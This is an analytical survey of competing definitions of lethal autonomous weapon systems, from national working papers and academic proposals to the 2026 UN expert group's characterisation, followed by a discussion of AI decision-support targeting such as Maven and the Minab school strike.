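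Taddeo and Blanchard compare the list with a definition that the Chinese military used in 2011, which describes a weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The two definitions hardly overlap, because a weapon that can distinguish its targets does not kill regardless of what they are.

The 2018 paper came out a few days before China's delegation called for a ban, according to Lawfare, and did not support one. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) reported that when campaigners asked, the delegation said it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development or production. Under such a narrow definition, China could back a ban and still develop and use almost any weapon that selects its own targets.

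China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) now uses the same five characteristics to describe "unacceptable" weapons, which it says states should prohibit, and leaves the definition of LAWS open. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous, but people must always control them and be able to suspend them at any time. Each country would decide how to regulate these weapons. China argued that autonomy at some stages of an attack need not make the attack indiscriminate, and that a general prohibition could weaken legitimate defence.

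Some weapons fall into neither class. Suppose a drone attacks only radars, never learns, and has no radio link, so nobody can recall it. It lacks two of the five characteristics that would make it unacceptable, but it isn't acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. Weapons like this are far more likely to exist than ones with all five characteristics, and the proposal doesn't settle what to do with them.

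### France and the chain of command

France's 2016 working paper, which Taddeo and Blanchard quote, described LAWS as fully autonomous systems that did not yet exist. They would have "absolutely no link (communication or control) with the military chain of command" and would move, adapt to their surroundings and fire without human validation. France expected that they would "most likely" teach themselves, since nobody could program every battlefield situation in advance.

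France's definition excludes a drone that headquarters can recall by radio, even if nobody ever uses the radio. It also excludes any weapon fixed to the ground. France described the weapons that remain as unpredictable, yet able to choose targets in full compliance with humanitarian law, and these two properties are hard to reconcile.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots recorded that France was one of five states that explicitly rejected negotiating new law in April 2018. France's definition made this position easier to hold, because under it there was nothing yet to regulate. Russia (2018) similarly argued that existing systems with a high degree of automation or autonomy should not count as LAWS.

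By 2022, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, France had joined Germany and five other European states in proposing to outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other lethal weapons with autonomous features. France, like China, now used its narrow description to set what would be banned rather than what the talks would cover. This seems a real improvement, because weapons outside a narrow ban can still be regulated, whereas a narrow description of the subject excludes them from discussion.

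### Twelve official definitions

Taddeo and Blanchard compared twelve definitions that states and international organisations endorsed or used in official documents between 2012 and 2020. The four features they found most often were autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control, and the purpose of use.

Only the French and Chinese definitions mentioned learning. Several treated autonomy as the absence of human control, which Taddeo and Blanchard consider a mistake, because a person may still be able to stop a machine that operates without help. Canada, Israel, Germany and Britain mentioned no specific purpose for the weapons. Taddeo and Blanchard also complain that none of the twelve definitions specifies the steps that people hand over to the machine. That seems unfair to the Red Cross, whose entry in their own table lists searching, detecting, identifying and tracking.

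Counts such as "two of the twelve" mean little because the sample is uneven. NATO was defining autonomous systems in general, Norway noted that it had not settled on a legal definition, and Israel mostly warned against the idea that weapons "decide" anything. The comparison is more useful for showing how much a small difference in wording can matter. The Dutch definition is close to the American one, except that it requires a human to decide to deploy the weapon knowing that nobody can stop the attack once it is launched. A Phalanx crew can stop their gun, so it is autonomous under the American definition but not under the Dutch one.

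### Taddeo and Blanchard's own definition

Their own definition runs to more than a hundred words. It has five main parts:

- The weapon is an "artificial agent".
- At the very minimum, it can change its own internal states to achieve a goal in a changing environment, without another agent's direct intervention.
- It "may also" be able to change its transition rules, the rules by which it moves from one state to another.
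- Someone deploys it with the purpose of exerting kinetic (physical) force against a person or object.
- It can identify, select *or* attack the target without another agent's intervention.

Human control is a way of operating an autonomous weapon, so a weapon can be autonomous whether or not a human controls it. Lethal autonomous weapons are those whose goal is to use force against human beings.

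The distinction between states and rules comes from the philosophers Floridi and Sanders, who call the ability to change state "autonomy" and the ability to change the transition rules "adaptability". A gun that switches from searching to tracking to firing is changing its state. If it also revised its conditions for firing after each engagement, it would be changing its transition rules.

### Automatic or autonomous?

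Taddeo and Blanchard believe computer science offers a clear distinction between "automatic" and "autonomous". An automatic device, such as a landmine, has no goal and only reacts to a trigger. An autonomous one changes its internal states without another agent's direct intervention, which they treat as a yes-or-no test. Both weapons that follow fixed rules and weapons that learn can pass it. The Phalanx is probably autonomous by this test, although Britain called it automated.

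The distinction between automatic devices and autonomous weapons is less clear than Taddeo and Blanchard suggest. A mine with a timer that disarms it after thirty days changes its own state with nobody near it. Their example of an autonomous weapon that relies on fixed rules, a sensor that detects an incoming object and triggers a shot, sounds very much like their description of an automatic device.

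The Red Cross has concluded that there is no clear technical distinction between automated and autonomous systems. Britain's defence ministry came to much the same view in a 2018 concept note, a year after publishing separate definitions of the two.

Lundgren and Wood prefer a sliding scale, with simple mechanisms at one end and full moral agents at the other. In their view, machines only execute processes and never make decisions in the sense that matters to ethics or law, so in one sense every machine is automatic. A scale probably fits the engineering better than a sharp line, but a regulator who adopts one still has to choose where on it the rules begin.

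### Objections to the wording

Lundgren and Wood go through Taddeo and Blanchard's definition term by term. They argue that "artificial agent" would cover a human clone, and that it would exclude every existing machine because agency implies the ability to take responsibility for one's choices. This objection is weak, because Taddeo and Blanchard take the word from computer science, where an agent needs no such ability. Lundgren and Wood accept that engineers and philosophers mean different things by "autonomy", and they could accept the same for "agent".

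Lundgren and Wood have a better case against the phrase "deployed with the purpose of". Under that wording, an armed drone sent only to observe would not be an autonomous weapon, but it would become one in mid-air if its operators switched it to strike mode. Lundgren and Wood want the classification to depend on what the system was designed to do, which at least stays the same from one mission to the next.

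They also find "kinetic force" against a "physical entity" too narrow, since it excludes jamming and attacks on software. The narrower wording might suit a treaty on drones better, though, because such a treaty may not need to cover computer viruses.

### Unlawful by definition?

The most serious charge is that the definition is not neutral, although Taddeo and Blanchard set out to write a value-neutral one. Lundgren and Wood apply to it their general objection to definitions that require learning in the field:

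1. The definition makes it essential to an autonomous weapon that it can change its internal states, and potentially its programming.
2. A weapon that may change itself after testing would fail its Article 36 review.
3. Such a weapon may also be too unpredictable for anyone to direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects, and Additional Protocol I forbids attacks of that kind.
4. It would therefore be illegal to deploy anything that meets the definition, so the definition is not neutral.

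Taddeo and Blanchard's wording doesn't support the conclusion. They wrote that a weapon "may also" be able to change its transition rules, which makes this optional, and they explicitly say that a rule-based system can qualify as autonomous. The only change they require is in internal states. A guided missile's internal states change whenever it updates its estimate of the target's location, and armed forces routinely test and approve guided missiles.

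Lundgren and Wood have some grounds for their reading. Taddeo and Blanchard illustrate "internal states" with the layers, nodes and weights of a neural network. A network normally learns by changing its weights, so their illustration of the required ability looks more like the optional one. They later describe their definition as referring to an agent "endowed with some abilities for changing its transition rules", without the "may". They also criticise the American and Red Cross definitions for omitting adaptation. According to Lundgren and Wood, Taddeo and Blanchard's later papers use this definition to support criticisms that apply only to weapons that keep learning. Taddeo and Blanchard probably had learning weapons in mind, but a drone that never learns still meets their definition.

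The claim about testing is also too strong, because much depends on what the weapon can change. A drone that learns to correct for wind but cannot alter its target profile should be much easier to test than one that can revise the profile it uses to recognise tanks. The Lords committee of 2023 evidently thought that weapons that keep learning after deployment could be reviewed, since it asked the government to show that it could do this, with thresholds for when a new review is due.

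The neutrality argument is much stronger against China's 2018 list. Every weapon on that list has an indiscriminate effect, so its use would be unlawful whether or not it learned anything. Including only such weapons is reasonable in a list of things to ban, but not in a description of what the talks are about. Similarly, Lundgren and Wood would leave learning out of the basic definition, but think a narrower definition that includes it could help identify weapons worth banning in advance.

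### A base definition with parts to add

In their alternative, Lundgren and Wood first define autonomous systems in general as machine-based systems that can identify and pursue processes that further a goal set by a human, without human input at the time. They then add weapons to get their base definition of an autonomous weapon system: a machine-based weapon system that, once activated and "if properly functioning", can "identify, select, and engage targets without contemporaneous human input".

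This definition amends the standard one. "Machine-based" excludes dogs, bats and soldiers, but still allows a machine with some biological parts. With "if properly functioning", a broken autonomous weapon still counts as autonomous, and a missile does not count as autonomous just because a fault makes it chase the wrong ship. Lundgren and Wood admit that the definition is still too broad for most purposes, and expect people to add terms to it.

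Suppose negotiators want to ban drones that hunt people. The base definition covers those drones, but it also covers the Phalanx and the Harpy.

Negotiators could begin with the level of autonomy. Lundgren and Wood's template leaves this blank, as "level *n*", and whoever uses it must explain the scale. The negotiators might choose a level at which no supervisor has time to stop an attack. This would exclude a Phalanx whose crew can realistically intervene, but include a drone with a stop button that nobody could press in time.

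The next part of the definition is the functions. Lundgren and Wood suggest a model that divides an attack into six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The negotiators would probably name only the first five, because including "assess" would let a manufacturer escape the ban by having a person inspect the damage afterwards.

Lethality is harder to define. A household hammer can kill, and high explosives need not kill if people aim them only at objects, so Lundgren and Wood recommend "designed to be lethal" or "designed to be less lethal". The first wording would exclude a drone that hunts people with rubber bullets. The negotiators might leave lethality out of the definition.

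The last addition is the target class, anti-personnel or anti-materiel. Choosing "anti-personnel" excludes the Harpy, which attacks radars, even if it kills the people operating them. It also excludes a drone that destroys lorries with their drivers inside. Lundgren and Wood acknowledge that a weapon aimed at equipment may be lethal by design, but think its targets make the moral and legal questions simpler.

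The finished definition would read roughly: a machine-based anti-personnel weapon system, designed to be lethal, that, when working properly and once activated, can find, fix, track, target and engage individuals without human input at the time, and without a supervisor who has time to stop it. This is far narrower than the base definition. Unlike the British and French definitions, it was built so that readers can see which words exclude which weapons, and anyone who objects to an exclusion can tell which words to dispute.

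Lundgren and Wood's template has a technical fault, because any functions added to it replace "identify, select, and engage" instead of joining them. Someone could fill the blank with "track" alone and call the result a refined definition of autonomous weapons, although a weapon that only tracks does not meet the base definition. A refinement should only narrow what the definition covers. Drafters could avoid the problem by keeping the original three verbs and adding to them.

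### Can a schema serve a treaty?

A treaty that bans weapons with "autonomy of level *n*" must specify *n*, and states would argue about that value as they have argued about whole definitions. Lundgren and Wood hope that the people who draft a definition will be honest about their political aims. In 2024, Britain was fairly honest that it wanted no definition.

In *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), the United States proposed that the Geneva group identify characteristics of LAWS rather than negotiate a definition. States can agree on a list of characteristics more easily if it leaves open how many of them a weapon must have. An unfilled schema is easy to agree on for the same reason.

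A schema fits better with the Geneva plan of a broad characterisation and narrower bans, since the base definition could serve as the characterisation and refined definitions could specify what is banned. The Chinese and European proposals of 2022 already had roughly this structure. A schema would not remove Britain's objection, because the base definition still depends on what a weapon can do, and so includes weapons whose owners never let them act alone. But the objection might matter less if the base definition carried only light duties, such as a legal review and a named commander, and the ban applied only to the narrower class.

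Checking compliance would remain difficult, because the same drone could carry a target profile for lorries one day and for people the next. Inspectors enforcing a ban on the anti-personnel version would need to see the target profiles, which few armed forces are likely to show them.

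## The United Nations working characterisation of 2026

After more than a decade of competing national definitions, the states in the GGE agreed on 4 September 2026 on one description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. It appears in paragraph 25 of the group's final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines the paragraph. Its opening sentence describes such a system as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and of doing so both "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

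Three sub-paragraphs qualify that sentence. Delegates went through drafts of them on 31 August, according to the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial automatic transcript.

- Sub-paragraph (a) deals with targets that people choose. A system still counts if people only determined a set of potential targets, or the characteristics of those targets. It does not count if the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets.
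- Sub-paragraph (b) deals with uses that kill nobody. A system still counts if someone uses it in a way that only injures people or damages objects.
- Sub-paragraph (c) keeps the description open to later understandings, so states could still revise it or agree to exclude particular weapons.

*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report published by Geo News, said that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining such weapons. The group called this text a "characterisation", although Australia, China and others also used the word "definition" during the debate. Czechia explained that a characterisation identifies which systems the group's discussions cover, without establishing a final or legal meaning.

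### From "identify and/or select" to "is capable of"

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced the first draft in 2024. He later described it, in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, as a synthesis of states' proposals and the group's earlier work. The opening sentence then went through several versions:

| Version | How the parts fit together | What the system does |
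|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | "integrated combination" | "identify and/or select", and engage |
| December 2025 | "functionally integrated combination" | "can identify, select, and engage" |
| June 2026 | "functionally integrated technological components" | can identify, select and engage |
| Chair's proposal, 31 August 2026 | components "that operate together" | identify, select and engage "with lethal force" |
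| Final report, September 2026 | "operating together" | "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging", with loss of life |

The Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that the group had provisionally agreed on the "and/or" wording, under which a weapon that engaged targets also had to either identify or select them. The final text requires all three functions. On paper this is narrower, because it excludes a weapon that selects and attacks targets from among those a person has identified. The difference disappears if selecting a target already includes identifying it, as Sari thinks it should. Delegations disputed the word "identify" in September 2025, and the chair put it back in December.

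*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the chair replaced "user" with "operator" in the same revision. A "user" could be the commander who orders an attack, while "operator" more naturally means the person at the controls. A weapon might therefore fit the opening sentence even if its commander was closely involved. Sub-paragraph (a) partly makes up for this because it also covers the decisions of planners and commanders.

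Mexico valued the phrase "functionally integrated" because it made clear that a system's parts need not be in one place, but Britain complained that it had no understood definition. The chair replaced it with "operate together", which he said meant the same thing in simpler language.

In EJIL: Talk!, Sari doubts that "operating together" means the same as "functionally integrated". A military weather station may send data to a missile battery that can fire without it. The station would not have been functionally integrated with the battery, but the two might well be "operating together". In a network of sensors, software and launchers, the sensor that finds a target and the launcher that fires at it may change from one attack to the next, so nobody could say in advance exactly which combination is the autonomous weapon system. Sari adds that equipment that is not itself a weapon might need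 an Article 36 review because it *may* contribute to an attack.

Read literally, the text describes the whole combination, so a radar on its own is not a lethal autonomous weapon system. But Sari's concern about reviews still applies, because the radar's owner has to know whether the radar is part of such a system. Australia told the group that the text was not meant to cover decision-support systems that supply information to these weapons, but the opening sentence contains no such exception.

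The chair's draft of 31 August also dropped "can", so that the components would "operate together *to*" identify, select and engage. Ireland objected that "to" might refer to the designers' intent instead of what the system could do. Israel preferred "to" because it tied the components more closely to those functions. India liked it as a compromise between "can" and "designed to". The group finally chose "is capable of", which is, if anything, more explicit than "can".

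### Capability and design

Shortly before the group adopted the report, the chair read out the understandings on which the group had proceeded, according to the UN transcript of 4 September. The words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement. The characterisation does not depend on what a system was designed for or on its primary function. The group had considered proposals to use those criteria and had not adopted them.

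China had made one of these proposals four days earlier. It wanted the text to cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". It argued that otherwise a device meant to mark targets or light up a battlefield would count as a lethal autonomous weapon system because it might hit someone in extreme circumstances.

The chair replied that armed forces have often used weapons for something other than their original purpose. His example was the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which turned out to be a very effective anti-tank weapon. He also thought designers' intentions were not always clear.

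His reply is persuasive, particularly for software-controlled weapons, whose function can change with an update. China's example is also weaker than it looks, because a flare that lands on a soldier kills him by accident, without selecting and engaging a target. But a capability test does have the drawback, which Britain raised in 2024, of covering weapons whose owners never let them act alone.

Design may also matter because the opening sentence doesn't define "weapons", and many armed forces define weapons by what people designed or intended them to do. A self-driving car can kill a pedestrian, but it falls outside paragraph 25 because it normally contains no weapon. The insurgent's car that rams the gates of a base is harder to classify. It might qualify if using a car as a weapon makes it one, but not if a weapon must have been designed as one, however capable the car is.

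### When has a person determined the target?

Like the Red Cross's 2015 formula, paragraph 25 lacks the words "once activated" and "further", so a government could argue from its opening sentence alone that choosing a type of target counts as human intervention. Sub-paragraph (a) rules out that argument, so a Harpy that searches for any radar in its library falls under the characterisation.

The characterisation excludes a missile that a crew fires at one known ship. It also excludes a weapon sent against a "specific group of targets", a phrase whose meaning delegates discussed for much of the last week. The chair recorded that it means a group that the people responsible for the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they name only a category and the system decides which objects in it to engage, the characterisation still covers the system.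 This is very close to the Pentagon's distinction between the six tanks at a crossroads and any tank of that model.

Bangladesh, Panama and Colombia preferred "group of specific targets", which the ICRC had also supported. Bangladesh wanted people to determine every individual target in the group. The chair refused because the word "group" would then add nothing. In his version, an officer can choose a convoy without picking out each lorry.

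According to the UN transcript of the morning meeting on 1 September, Norway understood a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road to be a specific group, because its members are together in space and time. Enemy combatants A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield would not be a specific group, even if an operator had identified each of them. On this reading, a weapon sent against three named but scattered people would count as autonomous, while one sent against a convoy of unnamed vehicles would not. That seems the wrong way round if the aim is to find out whether a human chose the targets. The chair's later explanation may be more sensible on this point, because it doesn't require the members of a group to be together.

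Several delegations also worried about time. Ireland argued that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the further it travels. A weapon could lie dormant for months after its operator had chosen a target and still fall outside the characterisation. Brazil proposed an addition, and the chair suggested also requiring people to determine "the moment of engagement".

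Pakistan called this the most important improvement in the text. It read the two conditions as cumulative, so that a weapon would be excluded only if people determined both its target and the moment of attack. Türkiye read the addition the same way but opposed it, because loitering munitions and fire-and-forget missiles would then fall under the characterisation. Nigeria and Belgium thought the addition might exclude more weapons. Türkiye and Pakistan's reading was logically correct, because an extra condition makes an exclusion harder to satisfy.

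The phrase was also impractical because, as Singapore pointed out, nobody can specify exactly when a torpedo or missile will strike a moving target. Britain suggested "circumstances of engagement", the United States suggested "the timing of the attack", and Singapore suggested a duty to take "anticipated circumstances" into account. India and Singapore noted that another paragraph of the report already dealt with the duration and area of an operation, which is also how the Pentagon's directive handles time. The understandings the chair recorded on 4 September concern who determined the targets and do not mention timing.

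A larger difficulty is that sub-paragraph (a) fits poorly with the rule that a system is classified by its capability. Suppose a drone can search a valley for any tank. On Monday its crew sends it to destroy one tank they have already found, and the exclusion appears to apply. On Tuesday the crew lets it search, and it counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system, although its capability hasn't changed. That may be workable for rules on how people carry out attacks, but it is less useful to a lawyer who has to review the drone before anyone has planned an attack. That lawyer would be wise to assume that the crew will sometimes let it search.

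### What "lethal" means

Paragraph 25 bases lethality on what a weapon is capable of, rather than on its design or a particular use. If lethality depended on use, nobody could classify a weapon until it had fired, and a drone that missed its target would not count as lethal. A definition based on design would let a government describe its drone as an anti-vehicle weapon without accounting for the driver.

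The opening sentence of the June draft mentioned lethality only in the name of the weapons. Russia, South Korea, Israel and others wanted a separate reference, arguing mainly that the group's mandate concerns *lethal* autonomous weapon systems. South Korea also wanted the word to keep its plain meaning, and Greece called lethality a crucial element. When others objected that humanitarian law doesn't define "lethal force", Ukraine replied that it doesn't define "violence" or "collateral damage" either.

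Panama, Cuba, Brazil, Austria and Peru were among the states that opposed the addition. Humanitarian law protects civilians from injury as well as death, and it also protects civilian objects. Panama's delegate asked whether the text would exclude a weapon that severed a civilian's limb but didn't kill. Belgium feared that the phrase would exclude cyber and less-than-lethal weapons, and recalled that accepting the word "lethal" at all had been a major concession.

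Switzerland proposed the word "force" alone, which Canada, Denmark and Norway preferred and the United States was willing to consider. Brazil suggested "physical force", which would have excluded purely electronic effects without requiring anyone to say whether a weapon kills. Brazil's wording may have been the clearest option, but the chair had doubts about it.

He also suggested defining "lethal force" as in criminal law, as force that a reasonable person would consider likely to cause death *or* serious bodily injury. This would have answered part of Panama's objection, but the final text doesn't use the phrase. It refers instead to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", which is closer to Russia's request for language about lethal consequences. On 31 August the chair had told Russia that it would be strange to describe a result, because one knows the result only after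 using the weapon. The final wording avoids that problem only because it describes what the weapon "is capable of" doing.

Under sub-paragraph (b), a drone that can kill remains a lethal autonomous weapon system even if, in a particular use, it wounds someone, destroys an empty lorry or misses. This answers Panama's question about the lost limb, as long as the weapon could have killed.

Senegal asked whether an autonomous system should be excluded just because it has no lethal force. The chair replied that sub-paragraph (b) includes such systems because it covers injury and damage. The adopted text doesn't support this. The chair himself explained on 4 September that the sub-paragraph applies only to systems with the capability described in the opening sentence, so it doesn't cover a system that cannot kill. This gap affects few physical weapons, since even rubber bullets can kill. It matters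 more for jammers and some cyber weapons.

Missile defence raises the opposite problem. Lundgren and Wood object that debris falling from an interception can kill people on the ground, which makes anti-missile systems lethal. A test based on design would exclude the Phalanx gun, which is designed to protect a ship. The test in paragraph 25 is whether the gun can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. The victim doesn't have to be the target, so read literally, the paragraph covers the Phalanx. A defender of the text could answer that only deaths from the engagement itself should count, but debris is a fairly direct result of hitting a missile.

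### Who wanted a narrower text

Czechia asked the group not to automatically cover air and missile defences, or the systems that protect vehicles from incoming fire, because they have to react within strict time limits. Sub-paragraph (c) leaves room for states to exclude them later. India, Singapore and China were concerned about other existing weapons. China noted that armed forces had used passively activated weapons since the First World War, and that a test based on the moment of engagement would bring many non-autonomous ones into the text.

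France was less worried about the boundary. It pointed out that humanitarian law still applies to any weapon outside the characterisation, so a narrow text creates no legal void. Such a weapon would, however, be exempt from any new rules that states later attach to the characterisation, which gives governments a reason to care where the boundary lies.

Türkiye accepted the report on 4 September with a long list of conditions, recorded in full in the UN transcript. It regarded paragraph 25 as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. It read the word "must" throughout the report as reflecting existing obligations, which bind each state only as far as that state has accepted them. This affects weapons reviews, because Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I. Türkiye also denied that the report's references to human judgement and control created new legal standards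 or required constant direct control of a weapon, and it opposed using the group's work as a step towards a legally binding instrument.

The Kargu-2 also comes from Türkiye, whose delegate had named loitering munitions among the weapons that the timing condition would cover. Türkiye's statement doesn't change the wording of paragraph 25, but it shows how little a state had to concede to join the consensus. Türkiye could accept the description while rejecting most of the consequences that others hoped would follow from it.

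The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted to keep the characterisation broad and make the rules stricter. In its August working paper, it praised the draft for reflecting areas of convergence and preserving carefully crafted wording. Besides its proposed ban on targeting people, the ICRC (2026) recommended in a summary of that paper that a future treaty limit autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature". Under this rule, an autonomous weapon could attack a tank but not a farmhouse that soldiers were using as a headquarters, because the farmhouse is a military objective only through its use. Both rules depend on a broad characterisation, because they would not apply to weapons that states exclude from it.

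Some supporters of new law were disappointed with the report as a whole. In the UN transcript of 3 September, the chair explained that he had deleted one draft paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while the weaker "should" risked diluting existing obligations. Austria complained of important deletions and of last-minute changes from a few delegations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the report understated the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

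### The November Review Conference

The GGE could only make recommendations, so it asked the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, to endorse the set of elements and to decide by consensus how the work should continue. At the preparatory meeting in September, Austria argued that another mandate for discussion alone would not resolve the outstanding issues, and called for negotiations on a protocol. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and thought states should decide for themselves how to keep weapons under human control.

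Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. On 18 November the ICRC warned in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states had to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Under the consensus rule, a majority was not enough. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reported that the parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia.

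On 20 November the conference instead extended the expert group's drafting work to 2028. It left the group to recommend whether the resulting text should be legally binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Paragraph 25 therefore remains a working text and is not part of any treaty. Sari expects the questions it leaves open to come up again in any future negotiations, and states may defend their positions harder once legal duties depend on the answers.

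## Software that plans or carries out attacks

A decision-support system can propose the target, weapon and timing of an attack. Most definitions of an autonomous weapon exclude such a system as long as a person gives the order to fire. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the international debate on military AI was mostly about autonomous weapons until 2023, when it began to include other uses. Reports from Gaza and Ukraine then drew policymakers' attention to decision support.

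### What decision-support systems do

A decision-support system may describe a situation (by flagging relevant images, for instance), predict where enemy troops will move, or recommend a target or a plan. Blanchard and Bruun (*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, 2025) note that one program can do any or all of these. Wood and colleagues (*Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026) treat processing intelligence and recommending targets as separate uses, each with its own problems. That seems sensible, since a program that counts the lorries in a photograph leaves an officer much more to decide than one that ranks them for attack.

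Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases. Commanders set goals, staff list targets and match weapons to them, forces carry out the mission, and analysts assess the results. An autonomous weapon works only in the third phase. Decision-support software can contribute to all four, though its use in setting goals is probably still mostly an aspiration. When staff draw up lists, a program might suggest someone as a target because their daily movements resemble those of people already under suspicion. During a mission, Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses phone locations to alert operators when a chosen target arrives at a particular place.

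Most definitions exclude decision-support software because it does not itself attack anything. If it mistakes a civilian for a fighter, harm follows only if somebody believes the output and acts on it, whereas an autonomous weapon that makes the same mistake attacks unless something stops it. Sari also draws this distinction and concludes that the rules on weapons govern a system that itself applies force, because it is a weapon. Sari expects the computers aboard weapons to remain far less capable than those at a headquarters. Most definitions may therefore leave out the software with the most influence over who gets attacked.

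A change of settings can move a system across this line. The American Patriot air-defence system detects and selects targets, then either lets an operator decide whether to engage, in manual mode, or engages the target on its own, in "auto-fire" mode. Some experimental programmes connect AI to fire-control systems so that the software can automatically cue a weapon for its user.

It is unclear whether decision-support systems need the legal review that Article 36 requires for new weapons. Blanchard and Bruun report that the Red Cross would require a review of software built into a weapon platform, which it considers a "means" of warfare, and of software that influences how forces use their weapons, which it considers a "method". On that view, lawyers could review the software without first deciding whether it is a weapon.

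### Maven in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military, is one of the best-documented examples. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how it works. Computer-vision models find possible targets in live drone or satellite video and mark each with a yellow box. In the same interface, a user picks one, compares the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war.

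Palantir added Anthropic's Claude to Maven in late 2024. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders could then generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that war, which began on 28 February 2026. According to the White House, American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

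Under the Pentagon's directive, Maven is not an autonomous weapon, because it does not engage targets by itself. Defense One (2026) reported that the department's policy still requires humans to select all targets. That may well describe how staff plan strikes, but it can't be true of every weapon, because the directive lets some select their own targets after senior review. According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

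On the first day, American missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The school had once been part of a military base. According to Klare, Central Command's preliminary assessment was that American intelligence maps did not show that it had since become civilian.

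Accounts of AI's role in the strike differ. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's internal review. The headline overstates AI's role, because the investigators listed overreliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts. The Pentagon had not published the review by late October, when the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. If he is right, a ban on autonomous weapons would not have applied to this strike.

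### Approval in seconds

Critics of decision support object that a person who approves a recommendation within seconds adds very little to it. People tend to trust an automated system's output over their own judgement, which is called automation bias. Blanchard and Bruun warn that decision support can then become a "de facto" autonomous weapon, whose operator passively approves what the software proposes. Their example is Habsora ("the Gospel"), an Israeli system that recommends targets in Gaza. A human formally authorises each strike, but the system is reportedly set up to move quickly from recommendation to attack. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

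A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but each approval could have taken longer, because many officers work at once and planners had probably examined many of the targets before the war. Defense One describes a longer process, in which intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and "no strike" lists of places such as schools. Specialists then match munitions to targets, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. Maven shortens at least some of these stages.

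Speed may not be the main problem. If the Minab error came from an old map, a careful officer who spent an hour with the same map might have approved the strike too. To stop it, the officer would have needed evidence that the software hadn't supplied and enough authority to refuse, which extra time makes more likely but doesn't guarantee.

It seems better to regulate approval directly, for example by requiring independent evidence for each target, and to leave the definition of an autonomous weapon alone than to stretch it so that token approval no longer counts as human intervention. Under the stretched definition, whether Maven, a cruise missile and the officer approving the strike together made up an autonomous weapon would depend on how conscientious the officer was, and no inspector could apply that test.

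Blanchard and Bruun think states could reasonably add decision support to the existing Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, create a separate process for it, or make no special arrangement. Adding it to the Geneva talks would draw on a decade of expertise, but the talks would have to cover either only the few systems that most resemble weapons or the whole subject, which also includes supply chains and conflict forecasting.

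There is little public evidence for CSIS's conclusion that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of rigour. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after the military introduced AI, although the timing alone doesn't show that AI was the cause.

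### Cyber weapons

Software can also attack without a missile, as in a cyberattack. Taddeo and Blanchard's definition excludes such attacks because it requires kinetic force. Lundgren and Wood would instead have each refined definition name its domain, so that a rule about cyberattacks covers only cyberattacks.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) defines an autonomous cyber weapon as a cyber system that operates within an authorisation set by a state. The system itself picks targets from a given set and decides whether to exploit, persist in, extract data from, disrupt or destroy each one, and nobody approves the individual attacks as they happen. A system does not qualify if a person authorises each action against each target.

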